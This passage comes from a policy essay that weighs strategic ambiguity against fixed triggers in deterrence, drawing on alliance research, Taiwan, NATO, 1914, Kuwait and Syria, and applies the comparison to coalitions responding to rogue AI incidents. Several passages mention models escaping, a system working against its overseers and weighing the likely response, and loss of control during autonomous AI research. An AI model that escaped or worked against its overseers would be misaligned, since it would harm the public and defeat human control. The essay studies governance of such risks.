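China has not invaded Taiwan, as supporters of ambiguity would expect, but Benson acknowledges that the peace may have had other causes. Circumstances have also changed. According to Brookings (2026), China now has the world's largest navy and accounts for about 28% of global manufacturing, against 17% for the United States, and its forces routinely rehearse attacking or isolating Taiwan. An uncertain threat might be frightening enough from a much stronger country but not from one of similar strength.

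According to the Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan*, replacing ambiguity with a clear promise would require the United States to define which contingencies count, including blockades and harassment short of war, and specify how it would respond to each. It would also need the forces to do so, agreed roles for its allies, lasting support at home and some way to discourage Taiwan from taking risks. An AI coalition that wanted a fixed trigger would have to meet similar requirements.

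### Schelling's objection and Benson's reply

Schelling thought the treatment of Quemoy was a mistake. He argued that an opponent who can see a loophole in a government's commitment will take the threat less seriously. Fearon's model of tied hands and sunk costs leads to the same conclusion. A government that really intends to fight has every reason to prove it, so an opponent who sees only half a commitment infers that the government doesn't intend to fight. Half-commitments should therefore fail, and sensible governments should stop making them, so Fearon found it puzzling that they are so common.

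Benson replies that Schelling and Fearon left out moral hazard. They considered a defender and an aggressor, but not how the protected country reacts to the defender's promise. Once that reaction is included, even a determined defender has a reason to sound unsure, because it wants to restrain its ally. The aggressor can then no longer treat a vague promise as proof of weakness, since a determined defender might have made the same promise.

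That explains why a defender might want ambiguity, but not how it can create any. Benson considers several methods and finds problems with each:

- *Feigning weakness.* The defender could make a deliberately feeble promise. This is hard to study, because almost no alliance specifies a level of support that is obviously too low to be believed.
- *Deciding at random.* Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour built a model in which the defender randomises between helping its ally and abandoning it. The result depends on the ally being able to punish the defender by changing sides, and Chiang had nobody else to turn to.
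- *Telling each side something different.* Eisenhower tried this, but both sides may realise that the defender cannot honour both messages.

Benson settles on a *probabilistic commitment*, a single public promise that the defender will intervene with some probability, such as 25%. The promise is as credible as an unconditional one, and the only uncertainty is whether the defender will intervene.

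### How a 30% chance of help can restrain both sides

An example with invented figures shows why this could work. If the aggressor attacks, it gains 2 if the defender stays out and loses 8 if the defender intervenes. If the protected party behaves recklessly, it gains 3 if the defender intervenes and loses 2 if the defender stays out. Either party gets 0 by doing nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the defender intervenes.

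The aggressor expects to gain 2(1 − *p*) − 8*p*, or 2 − 10*p*, so it attacks only if *p* is below 0.2. The protected party expects to gain 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, so it is reckless only if *p* is above 0.4. Any probability of help between 0.2 and 0.4 deters both. A guarantee would deter the aggressor but make recklessness profitable, and a flat refusal to help would do the reverse.

Now suppose the aggressor gains 6 if nobody intervenes and loses only 4 if somebody does. Its expected payoff is 6 − 10*p*, so the probability of intervention must be above 0.6 to deter it. But the protected party still becomes reckless above 0.4, so no probability restrains both, and the defender has to choose which one to restrain. In this example, ambiguity works only against an aggressor that a small chance of intervention would deter. It fails against a more determined aggressor, which is presumably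 the kind that worries the defender most.

The defender must also persuade everyone that the probability is real. Once a war starts, the defender will be tempted to do whatever suits it best, and the other parties can often guess what that is. Benson therefore suggests making the decision depend on something the defender doesn't control. In a deliberately silly example, the defender would intervene if two randomly chosen world leaders were both taller than a third, which would happen one time in three, ignoring ties. More realistically, many alliances leave the decision to an outside body, and nobody knows at signing what it will decide.

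A coalition's own vote could serve the same purpose. Suppose four governments each have a 50% chance of voting to act, and they vote independently:

| Votes needed to act | Chance that the coalition acts |
|---|---|
| All four | 6% |
| At least three | 31% |
| At least two | 69% |
| Any one | 94% |

Only the three-vote rule falls between 0.2 and 0.4. In reality, the governments would consult each other and nobody would know the 50% figure, so a coalition could not set its odds this precisely. The voting rule still matters a good deal. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models coalitions that jointly own the means of retaliation and compares voting rules for a coalition of four. A rule that makes retaliation more likely deters better, but it also raises the risk that the coalition will escalate over a false alarm.

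In Benson's theory, how much ambiguity a defender wants depends on how powerful it is compared with its ally and the adversary, how much it values its ally's security, whether it agrees with its ally about how to settle disputes, and how easily it can observe the hostile acts that lead to war. A powerful defender has to be especially careful because its help is worth so much. It could promise only limited help, but its ally may not believe the limit, since a great power that enters a war will want to win it.

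The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* (2020) rejects the assumption that restraining an ally requires ambiguity in Taiwan's case. A defender could instead make a clear but conditional promise, such as to help only if the ally did not start the fight. Benson agrees that conditions can sometimes reduce moral hazard, but they work poorly if nobody can tell who started the fight, as with the skirmishes around Quemoy.

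An ally's boldness can also be useful. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, in *Inducing Deterrence Through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, compare an alliance, in which each side promises the other a certain amount of help, to an insurance policy. In a 1656 treaty, for instance, France promised Brandenburg 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and some artillery, and Brandenburg promised 2,400 men and 600 horses in return. Such insurance makes a country more willing to fight back if threatened. An aggressor that expects a fight may then leave the country alone, in which case the promised help isn't needed. Their model assumes that everyone believes the promises, so it does not address Schelling's worry about loopholes, but it does show that a defender should not always try to remove moral hazard.

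### When nobody knows the odds

In the example above, everyone knew the value of *p*, but in practice the odds are usually less clear. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, showed in 1961 that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Many would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. One explanation is that they assume the worst about the second urn, whichever colour they bet on.

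*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, which Lorenzo Stanca and Michael Porcellacchia presented in June 2023 at LERN, a University of Rouen economics research group, applies this idea to Taiwan. In their model, a great power decides whether to protect a smaller actor from another great power. If it stays neutral, the other power is more likely to attack, but if it promises protection, the smaller actor neglects its own defences. Stanca and Porcellacchia find that ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense deters best, because China behaves as if the United States would defend Taiwan, while Taiwan behaves as if the United States would not.

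This could solve the second case above, where no single probability worked. Suppose each party knows only that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A pessimistic aggressor assumes 0.7 and expects to lose 1 by attacking. A pessimistic ally assumes 0.3 and expects to lose 0.5 by being reckless. Both hold back, and the defender does not have to tell them different things.

But this relies on pessimism. An optimistic aggressor would assume 0.3 and expect to gain 3, and an optimistic ally would assume 0.7 and expect to gain 1.5, so the same ambiguity would encourage both. Leaders who start wars are often optimists. War Room (2026) lists Chinese overconfidence and continued uncertainty about the American commitment among the factors that could make a war over Taiwan more likely, and the two together would be particularly dangerous.

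Stanca and Porcellacchia add that only a great power clearly stronger than its rival can keep its promises ambiguous. Once the rival is about as strong and can also offer security guarantees, the smaller actor might change sides, so the first power has to make a firm promise to prevent that. They argued that this explained why the United States was about to abandon ambiguity over Taiwan. President Biden had seemed to be moving that way in October 2021, when he was asked whether the United States would defend Taiwan and answered "Yes, we have a commitment to do that", as RUSI's *Why ‘Strategic Ambiguity’ Trumps ‘Strategic Clarity’ on Taiwan* recounts. But in August 2026 War Room was still describing a lack of clarity, so the prediction has not yet come true.

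A third kind of ambiguity is about the defender's future commitment. Mei and Liu, in *Deterrence Through Ambiguity*, model deterrence over time and find that it is strongest when the defender is firm today but leaves its future commitment open. An aggressor that is sure to meet resistance whenever it attacks gains nothing by waiting, so if it is determined enough it may as well attack now. A modest chance that its prospects will improve gives it a reason to wait.

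### Secrecy about weapons

Governments can also be ambiguous about what they have, rather than what they will do. Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and he appears to have encouraged doubt about them in both periods. He told his inner circle that the weapons were gone but refused to make this public because he thought it would embolden his enemies. Israel has long been ambiguous about its nuclear weapons, perhaps to deter its neighbours without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

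Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, ask whether the world would be safer if inspectors could remove such doubts. In their model, a small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and a big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that does not want to attack, a hawk that wants to attack regardless, or an opportunist that would attack an unarmed small power but not a normal armed one. There is also a small chance that the small power is "crazy" and might share its weapons with terrorists. This gives a normal small power a reason to hide its weapons, because if it reveals them, the big power may conclude that it is crazy and attack.

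Weapons can reduce the damage an attack does to the small power and, if the big power can see them, deter opportunists. Secret weapons provide only the first benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would do 10 units of damage to the small power if it were unarmed and 6 if it were armed, and that the big power has a 10% chance of being a hawk and a 50% chance of being an opportunist. With inspections, the small power expects to lose 6 if unarmed, because hawks and opportunists both attack. If visible weapons deter all the opportunists, it expects to lose only 0.6 if armed, so arming reduces its expected loss by 5.4. Without inspections, arming reduces the expected loss by at most 2.4, even if every opportunist attacks. Inspections therefore give the small power a much stronger reason to arm.

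Ambiguity can substitute for weapons. A country that might be armed gets some protection from the doubt, so it has less need to arm. For the doubt to be genuine, some countries must secretly have weapons. If secrecy makes the small power unlikely to arm, every type of big power is better off with secrecy. If the small power is almost as likely to arm with or without secrecy, opportunistic big powers prefer inspections, which show them whom they can safely attack.

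Secrecy leads some opportunists to attack a country that turns out to be armed. These mistakes can make ambiguity bad for the small power even when it is good for the big one. Baliga and Sjöström find that communication can help. Opportunists demand inspections, while hawks and doves both send a conciliatory message, because neither needs to know whether the small power is armed and both would prefer that it wasn't. This works only if the small power thinks a hawk is fairly unlikely, since otherwise it would not trust the conciliatory message enough to hold back from arming.

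For AI, the model applies more to what governments reveal about their own systems than to whether a coalition should reveal its triggers. A country that is behind in AI might build more powerful systems if it expected inspectors to expose its weakness. The model also assumes that weapons never misfire, so it leaves out the main reason for wanting to see inside another country's AI projects, which is the risk that a system will malfunction.

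### Developers, rival states and rogue systems

No published work appears to defend strategic ambiguity by name for agreements on rogue AI incidents. Anyone making the case would have to adapt it from the study of alliances, where the defender's role corresponds fairly well to the coalition's.

The developer is in the position of a protected ally. If governments promise to isolate any escaped model within hours, an escape will do the developer less harm, and it may spend less on preventing one. This is closer to Taiwan neglecting its defences in Stanca and Porcellacchia's model than to Chiang provoking a conflict. Ambiguity gives the developer more reason to pay for its own safeguards, because it can't be sure of help. The effect is plausible, but nobody knows how large it is. Even with a firm promise, the developer would be far from fully insured, because it could still expect lawsuits,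 angry customers and scrutiny from regulators after an escape, even if the coalition contained the damage.

A rival state might hijack an AI agent and pass off the result as an accident, or run a reckless project of its own because it expects no one to interfere. Uncertainty about the response could make either plan less attractive, as Dulles hoped it would over Quemoy.

But the AI system itself has no equivalent in the Taiwan Strait. Deterrence cannot prevent an ordinary malfunction. The model that filed the visa applications was probably not weighing the chance of a joint response, and no threat would have stopped it. A more capable system that was actively working against its overseers might consider their likely response, and hiding the threshold could then have some value.

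In the worked example, the lower limit of 0.2 was there to deter the aggressor. Without an aggressor, only the upper limit remains, and the simplest way to keep the developer careful is to promise no help. That would defeat the coalition's purpose, which is to limit the damage. The example leads to this wrong answer because it counts only how the promise affects other people's behaviour. If a promise to defend an ally works, the defender may never have to keep it. But AI incidents will happen even if every developer is careful, and people bear the full harm each time the coalition stays out.

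Suppose an incident causes 100 units of loss if nobody responds and 20 if the coalition does, including losses from the response itself. If the coalition responds 30% of the time, the average loss per incident is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76. If it always responds, the average is 20. Guaranteeing a response would be worse overall only if it made developers so careless that incidents became more than 3.8 times as frequent, which is possible but would be a large effect. These figures are invented, and the comparison would change if the response were itself very destructive, such as shutting down a power grid.

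The coalition could also deal with careless developers more directly, by containing every serious incident and then charging the developer for the work. This would give the developer a reason to be careful, and nobody else would have to suffer to teach it a lesson. The coalition would have to establish who was responsible before charging anyone, which could take months, but containment would not have to wait.

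The benefit that Benson and colleagues found in moral hazard does not apply to AI incidents either. A bolder ally may deter an aggressor, but developers can't prevent a malfunction by taking more risks. If a guarantee leads them to do so, the extra risk has no offsetting benefit.

### Keeping room for judgement

Another argument for vague agreements, that nobody can list every incident in advance, carries over better to AI. Benson notes that security promises are often incomplete for this reason, apart from any wish to keep others guessing. It is hard to imagine a trigger drafted in 2025 mentioning visa forms or false homicide tips. A looser clause would at least let the parties discuss such cases without first arguing about whether the agreement applied.

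This argument supports discretion, but it does not require anyone to be uncertain about the coalition's intentions. A government could say openly which cases it is sure about and admit that it will have to judge the rest. A government that is vague in order to keep a developer nervous has to stay vague even about cases it has already decided. Once the treaty is signed, the first government should explain its thinking as it learns more, while the second should keep quiet.

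Governments will probably want different amounts of discretion. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that countries bargain for a flexible alliance if they mainly fear being dragged into a war by their ally, and for a firm one if they mainly fear abandonment. A country with a large cloud computing industry would have the most to lose from an obligation to switch off its data centres, so it would presumably want flexibility. A country that relies on foreign AI systems and could not contain an incident alone would want a firm promise. If both sign the same agreement, its wording may be closer to what the country that needed the agreement less wanted.

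Keeping discretion also avoids one danger of tying hands, which makes war more likely in Fearon's model. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. The defender remains free to fight or back down, but before it knows how determined it will be, it commits to a rule about which costly signals it will send at each level of determination. A law or an automated algorithm could enforce the rule. In the paper's model, this commitment leaves the defender better off and makes war less likely when governments would face only a limited penalty for backing down. That condition may well hold for AI incidents, since few voters would notice, let alone punish, a government's failure to cut off a cloud region.

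However, discretion can shrink once a crisis begins. The Modern War Institute article points out that a challenge to a commitment can change its value, leaving the guarantor with less freedom than it thought it had kept. If a coalition ignored its first serious incident, it might have no credibility by the second. Its members could therefore feel obliged to respond to the first even if the wording didn't require it. By contrast, War on the Rocks argues that nobody will search old speeches for clues about American resolve during a crisis over Taiwan, so strategists should stop trying to remove the ambiguity and work out how to use it.

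### The dispute over sabotaging rival AI projects

The nearest thing to a defence of ambiguity in AI policy comes from a debate about states sabotaging one another's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could dominate all others, so states would threaten to disable any rival project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. The paper called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It proposed that states make the standoff more stable by clarifying the "escalation ladder", the sequence of steps from espionage through covert sabotage to open attacks on data centres.

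Much of the criticism concerns where the line is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage needs clear red lines that states can monitor, communicate to one another and connect to some action they want to prevent. One such line could be training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. The paper says it is unclear whether states will meet these requirements for AI, and questions whether world leaders would carry out aggressive sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM can work only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and warns that a system that depends on shared understanding will always have someone who hasn't been informed.

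Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the complaint about red lines in two ways. First, they say that MAIM does have a red line. They argue that states should try to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research and development fully autonomously rather than merely assisting. Sabotage would clearly be justified, in their view, if a huge number of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves. They report an objection from David Abecassis, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, that such a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. They reply that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that better monitoring would let states choose an earlier line if necessary.

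Their second answer is that deterrence does not need precise lines, and that "ambiguity can be an asset". American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to the law, which constrains people effectively with loose terms such as "reasonable". They see tax law as one of the few areas that avoids such terms, and consider it particularly fragile.

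Both examples are weaker than they look. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, but that might be because it is difficult or because rivals would expect severe retaliation of an ordinary kind. "Reasonable" works in law largely because courts decide what it means and publish their decisions, so after a century of cases people have a fair idea of what it covers. States threatening to sabotage one another have no court, so each would judge its own case.

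Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague. Threatening sabotage if a rival builds "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be useless, because nobody agrees on what that is. They would start with ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks between governments. If the talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show that a rival had crossed a line. They treat ambiguity mostly as a starting point, to be used alongside precise red lines and regular communication, so their proposal gives less support to an agreement that is meant to stay vague.

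Hendrycks and Khoja report that critics, including Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, also warned that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead states to attack too early. The pair reply that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without MAIM, and *Against racing to AGI* agrees that the risk of escalation rises in both cases. But a vague threshold surely adds to it. Informed people disagreed for days about whether Anthropic had crossed even its published threshold for automated research. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement with less information and while fearing the worst.

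MAIM may conflict with a pre-agreed response to a rogue AI incident, because it threatens the projects of the people whose cooperation the response depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja count loss of control among the dangers of an intelligence recursion, which they think would give even a state's allies good reason for grave concern. Suppose a Chinese developer loses control of a model during such research, and Beijing is considering whether to use the new incident channel. If Chinese officials can't tell whether Washington would help or attack the data centre, they have a strong reason not to call.

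## What alliances and crises show about precise and vague commitments

No coalition has responded jointly to an AI incident, so supporters of fixed triggers and of ambiguity both take their evidence from military alliances. Benson counts 259 alliances that governments formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to a member. In 139, the members promised to fight if an outsider started the conflict. In 74, they promised to help unconditionally. The other 46 were ambiguous, meaning that no member automatically had to join a war.

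These categories correspond only loosely to the choice between fixed triggers and strategic ambiguity. A *conditional* pact comes closest to a fixed trigger, because it names the event that brings help. An *unconditional* pact sounds firmer but has almost no trigger. In August 1939 Britain promised to support Poland against any German action that threatened its independence, even indirectly, if Poland considered it vital to resist by force. Poland therefore had a large say in when Britain went to war. An *ambiguous* pact may name an event, but it lets members avoid helping even after the event happens. In the Triple Alliance of 1882, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy promised one another help against unprovoked attacks, but each could judge for itself what counted as provocation. In 1914 Italy decided that its allies were the aggressors and stayed out.

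Counting each type of commitment also takes judgement. Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, sorted much the same treaties into 64 unconditional, 139 conditional and 64 ambiguous commitments, with some treaties containing more than one.

### Disputes under each kind of wording

Benson tested whether the wording matters by looking at how often one country started a militarised dispute with another, in which a country uses, displays or threatens force. The data contain about 172,000 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. The comparison controls for whether the two countries were democracies, shared a border, were similarly powerful and had similar interests.

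| The target's alliance | Chance that the other country starts a dispute in a given year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63% |
| Conditional | 0.52% (18% lower) |
| Unconditional | about 0.79% (25% higher) |
| Ambiguous | No clear difference from having no alliance |

Conditional pacts do best, which favours fixed triggers, but the effect is small. The fall from 0.63% to 0.52% amounts to one fewer dispute in about 900 years for a typical pair of countries. The result also depends somewhat on which other factors the analysis includes. In theory, the effect should be stronger when a small country has a conditional pact with a major power, and it was. The chance of a violent attack on the small country fell by 39% in those cases.

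The result for unconditional pacts suggests that promising too broadly can be dangerous. Major powers that had such a pact with another major power were much more likely to suffer a violent attack than those without one. These pacts let members strike first if they feel threatened, and Schelling had pointed out that an enemy who expects you to attack anyway has a reason to attack sooner.

Ambiguous pacts work slightly better than the table suggests. Small countries with one faced roughly a third fewer non-violent disputes, such as threats and shows of force, but no fewer violent attacks. Perhaps a doubtful promise is enough to deter a government that is only testing its neighbour, but not one that is ready to fight.

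Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, asked whether having an ally makes a country start more disputes itself. They singled out revisionist countries, which had publicly said they wanted to change a rival's territory, government or policies. In the raw figures, revisionist countries with an unconditional pact started a dispute in 109 of 159 cases (69%), and those without one in 1,505 of 3,067 (49%). Other countries hardly ever started a dispute, even with an unconditional pact (21 of 10,294 cases).

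After allowing for other factors, Benson and colleagues still describe the effect on revisionist countries as dramatic, yet in their table the predicted probability rises only from 32.1% with no alliance to 32.5% with an unconditional pact. The table is probably misleading. Its figures match the sum of effects calculated for an average pair of countries, and those effects are bound to be tiny because such a pair almost never has a dispute. Applying the model's coefficients directly to a revisionist country gives about 32% with no alliance, 35% with a conditional pact and 47% with an unconditional one. That difference is substantial, but it rests on only 159 cases.

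So the danger of a broad promise depends heavily on who receives it, since signing a treaty doesn't seem to make a peaceful government aggressive towards its neighbours.

### How often governments keep their word

In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) compared what governments did with what each treaty required and found that 74.5% of alliances were honoured. Earlier studies had found that allies joined one another's wars only about a quarter of the time. They thought this figure understated allies' reliability, because many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and many don't require anyone to fight.

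The governments had not behaved any better, of course. The researchers had simply read the terms. This is what supporters of fixed triggers would predict, since specific terms make it possible to tell a broken promise from one that never applied. But specific terms can also release a government from helping when its partner needs it. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance in which the United States limited its obligation to cases of communist aggression. When India attacked Pakistan, a fellow member, in 1971, the treaty did not require the Americans to do anything. (A separate agreement from 1959 did commit them to Pakistan's defence.)

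Later estimates are lower. Storm reports that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, who extended the data to 2003, found that governments honoured 50% of all alliances and 41% of defence pacts. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, re-examined two centuries of wars with updated data and found that governments honoured about two-thirds of their alliances. Reliability was lower after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members, though a handful of closely related cases account for much of the decline.

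These figures cover only alliances tested by war. An alliance that deters every attacker is left out, because nobody finds out whether its members would have kept their promises. Storm thinks this partly explains why one dataset shows the United States honouring none of its commitments after 1945, even though most of its alliances have lasted. The researchers also classed an ally as reliable only if it joined the fighting, so sending weapons or warships did not count.

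The political scientists Nieman and Gibler found that allies in riskier surroundings were more likely to break their commitments, and that democracies were no more reliable than other governments once they accounted for this risk. Coalition members will therefore probably be more likely to waver during the most serious incidents.

### Governments choose the wording to fit the danger

Germany invaded Poland a week after Britain and Poland signed a treaty that was about as strong as a defence pact can be. In a raw comparison, the treaty counts as evidence that strong promises lead to war, even though Britain made its promise because war already looked likely. Benson warns that this kind of selection could distort all of the comparisons above.

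In an invented example, making a promise firm instead of vague halves the risk of a dispute, from 20% to 10% in dangerous regions and from 2% to 1% in quiet ones. Governments make 90 of their 100 firm promises in dangerous regions and 90 of their 100 vague ones in quiet regions. The average risk is then 9.1% under firm promises and 3.8% under vague ones. Anyone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that firm promises more than double the risk.

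Researchers can allow for measurable differences, such as borders and military power, but they can't easily measure how frightened a government was when it signed or what its diplomats privately thought of the ally.

There is good reason to think ambiguous treaties differ from others in such ways. Benson (2012), in *Testing the Implications for Alliance Design*, expects them to be more common between allies that are unequal or disagree. Zhang (2026), in *Explaining Ambiguity in Alliance*, found vaguer commitments where the protecting country was worse at screening the countries it might protect. If that is right, ambiguous treaties tend to start with less trustworthy partners. Given such partners, an ambiguous treaty may be working quite well even if it does no better than having no alliance.

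Bargaining also affects the wording of commitments. According to Leppo's 2025 dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, the Philippines pressed the United States for a more precise defence treaty in 1951, while the Americans wanted to keep it vague. South Korea's president asked for American help to be automatic in any future war, and Washington resisted. The Philippines and South Korea wanted precision because they feared being abandoned.

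Leppo scored bilateral defence treaties from 1945 to 2010 on how precise they were and how closely they tied the two countries' armed forces together. Precise triggers were rare. Of about 130 treaties, 15 clearly identified a target and only one clearly defined a location. The treaties with the highest combined scores for precision and military integration were associated with more conflict. Leppo suggests that governments may sign such treaties because they expect trouble, or that the treaties may embolden them. The data can't show which explanation is right, and because the score combines the two features, the result is only weak evidence about precision alone.

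### NATO's loose promise

NATO's 1949 founding treaty is a useful model for an AI coalition because it combines a named trigger with a loose obligation. Under Article 5, the members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America counts as an attack on them all. Each must then assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". European negotiators had wanted a more automatic obligation, but the Americans refused because the Senate would not give up Congress's power to declare war.

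Parts of the trigger are exact. Article 6 limits the territory Article 5 covers, and islands count only if they are in the North Atlantic area north of the Tropic of Cancer. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, Article 5 clearly did not apply, because the islands are in the South Atlantic. But the treaty does not define "armed attack".

NATO's members have invoked Article 5 once. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, they agreed that it would apply if the attacks had been directed from abroad. Almost three weeks later, on 2 October, they confirmed that this condition had been met, after American officials had briefed them on the evidence against al-Qaeda. The allies then agreed to share more intelligence and open their airspace, and sent NATO surveillance aircraft to patrol American skies. The United States began the war in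 Afghanistan outside NATO's command. A treaty drafted in 1949 would not have listed the allies' measures. Because the obligation was loose, they could choose what was useful, but they could also have done very little.

NATO is more openly ambiguous about cyberattacks. Its 2022 Strategic Concept states that "a single or cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could amount to an armed attack and lead the allies to invoke Article 5. The allies have said since 2014 that they would decide case by case. They have not published a threshold for deaths, costs or hours of disruption, partly because an attacker could then aim just below it.

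In 2022, a cyberattack knocked Albanian government services offline. Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, considered asking NATO allies to invoke Article 5 but decided against it. With a published threshold, Albania would have known whether the attack qualified, but Iran might also have known fairly precisely how much damage it could do without provoking the alliance.

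Governments find it much easier to use Article 4, which requires the allies to consult whenever one of them thinks its security is under threat. Poland and Estonia both used it in September 2025, after Russian drones and fighter jets entered their airspace. The condition is very loose, since it depends on one member's opinion, but that seems to work because the allies only have to hold a meeting.

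The United States has kept tens of thousands of troops in Europe, under a joint command that rehearses for war. An attack that killed some of them would probably draw the United States into the war whatever the treaty said, so NATO's long survival doesn't prove that Article 5's loose wording deters as well as firm wording would. A coalition that copied the wording without anything comparable to back it up would lack the stronger part of NATO's deterrent.

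### Would clarity have prevented a war?

#### Britain in July 1914

Before the First World War, Britain had an understanding with France and Russia, the Triple Entente, but no obligation to fight for either. In *Entente versus Alliance*, Niou and Zeigler (2024) use a mathematical model and historical precedents to argue that such an arrangement can work better than a formal alliance against a powerful threat. It leaves an enemy unsure whether the partners will help one another, but promises none of them unconditional support.

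The Triple Entente is also the most famous supposed failure of ambiguity. Throughout July 1914, Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, refused to promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral, or France and Russia that it would fight. Benson notes that many historians blame him for failing to prevent an avoidable war, and that some think he misled both sides about what Britain would do. Some evidence suggests that an earlier warning might have had more effect. On 29 July Grey warned the German ambassador that Britain might not stand aside if France became involved, and that night the German chancellor urged Austria-Hungary to accept mediation, but Austria-Hungary had already declared war on Serbia.

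Other historians doubt it. Germany's generals planned to beat France in weeks and did not expect Britain's small army to make much difference. An early promise might also have encouraged Russia and France to take more risks, which is the danger supporters of ambiguity worry about. And Grey may have been unable to make a firm promise, because much of the cabinet opposed going to war. In that case he was vague because he was waiting for his colleagues to decide, not as a strategy.

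Britain did have one clearer commitment, made in 1839 when it joined the other great powers in guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality. The guarantee failed to deter Germany, whose war plan required marching through Belgium, but it gave a divided British government something to agree on. As late as 29 July, the cabinet was treating Belgium as a question of policy, not legal obligation. On 2 August it agreed that a substantial violation of Belgian neutrality would compel Britain to act. Britain declared war on 4 August, when German troops crossed the border.

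#### Kuwait in 1990

On 25 July 1990, with Iraqi troops massing near Kuwait, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that the United States had no opinion on disputes between Arab countries, such as Iraq's with Kuwait. Iraq invaded eight days later. Benson summarises the usual criticism that mixed signals made the invasion possible, and that the United States might well have prevented it by declaring that it intended to respond with force.

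Glaspie's defenders point out that she also told Saddam to settle the dispute peacefully. Many officials in Washington and the region expected him to bluff or to seize a strip of disputed territory, and almost nobody expected him to take all of Kuwait. If the Americans had set a red line that July, they might well have tied it to the wrong event, or decided that a border dispute wasn't worth one. The failure seems to have come as much from not foreseeing a full invasion as from vague wording.

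Later that year Saddam did receive a clear threat. On 29 November the UN Security Council authorised the use of force unless Iraq left Kuwait by 15 January 1991, and a huge American-led army was already assembling in Saudi Arabia. He kept his troops in Kuwait and lost the war. This isn't quite a fair test of what clarity could have done in July, since giving up a conquest under threat is more humiliating than never starting one. But it shows that a clear threat can fail even with an army behind it.

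#### Syria in 2012 and 2013

In August 2012 President Obama said that Syria's government would cross a red line, and change his calculus, if it began moving or using "a whole bunch of chemical weapons". A year later a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's count. Obama prepared air strikes, but Britain's parliament voted against joining them, and he then asked Congress for approval that he seemed unlikely to get. Before Congress voted, Russia brokered a deal under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons.

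Critics regard this as the classic unkept threat and say America's enemies noticed that Obama did not strike when Assad crossed his red line. Obama's defenders reply that the threat achieved more than the strikes would have, because Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year. Both have a point. Syria evidently kept some of its weapons, since its forces used sarin again in 2017, but air strikes would probably not have destroyed most of the stockpile.

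Obama's red line on Syria was not a fixed trigger, though people often cite it as a warning against them. He didn't specify how much "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons was, or what he would do if his calculus changed. When the American government concluded in June 2013 that Syria had used chemical weapons on a small scale, Obama responded with more support for the rebels. By August, though, almost everyone was treating his remark as a promise of military action. His wording still left him free to choose a response, but in practice he had lost most of that freedom. A leader who uses a phrase like "red line" should probably expect the public to forget the qualifications attached to it.

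### What an unkept promise costs

Fearon's theory of tied hands depends on voters punishing leaders who back down, and researchers have tested this with surveys. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz gave more than 1,100 American adults a story about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in the other he threatened to send troops but did not. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher when he made the empty threat.

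Later experiments suggest that the penalty is easier to avoid than this implies. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that voters were more forgiving if the president said new information had changed his mind. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed that some of the disapproval is for making a threat at all, which earlier experiments had not separated from disapproval for failing to carry it out.

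Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that the mechanism matters much outside surveys. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they looked at real crises and found that leaders rarely make clear public threats that would trap them, because they prefer to keep their options open. They also argue that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. Syria fits this quite well, since many Americans opposed the air strikes and were unlikely to punish Obama for calling them off.

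If leaders avoid clear threats when they can, a coalition may struggle to get them to sign clear promises. The leaders who do sign may also have unusually strong reasons to keep their word, and this selection problem would make fixed triggers look more effective than they are.

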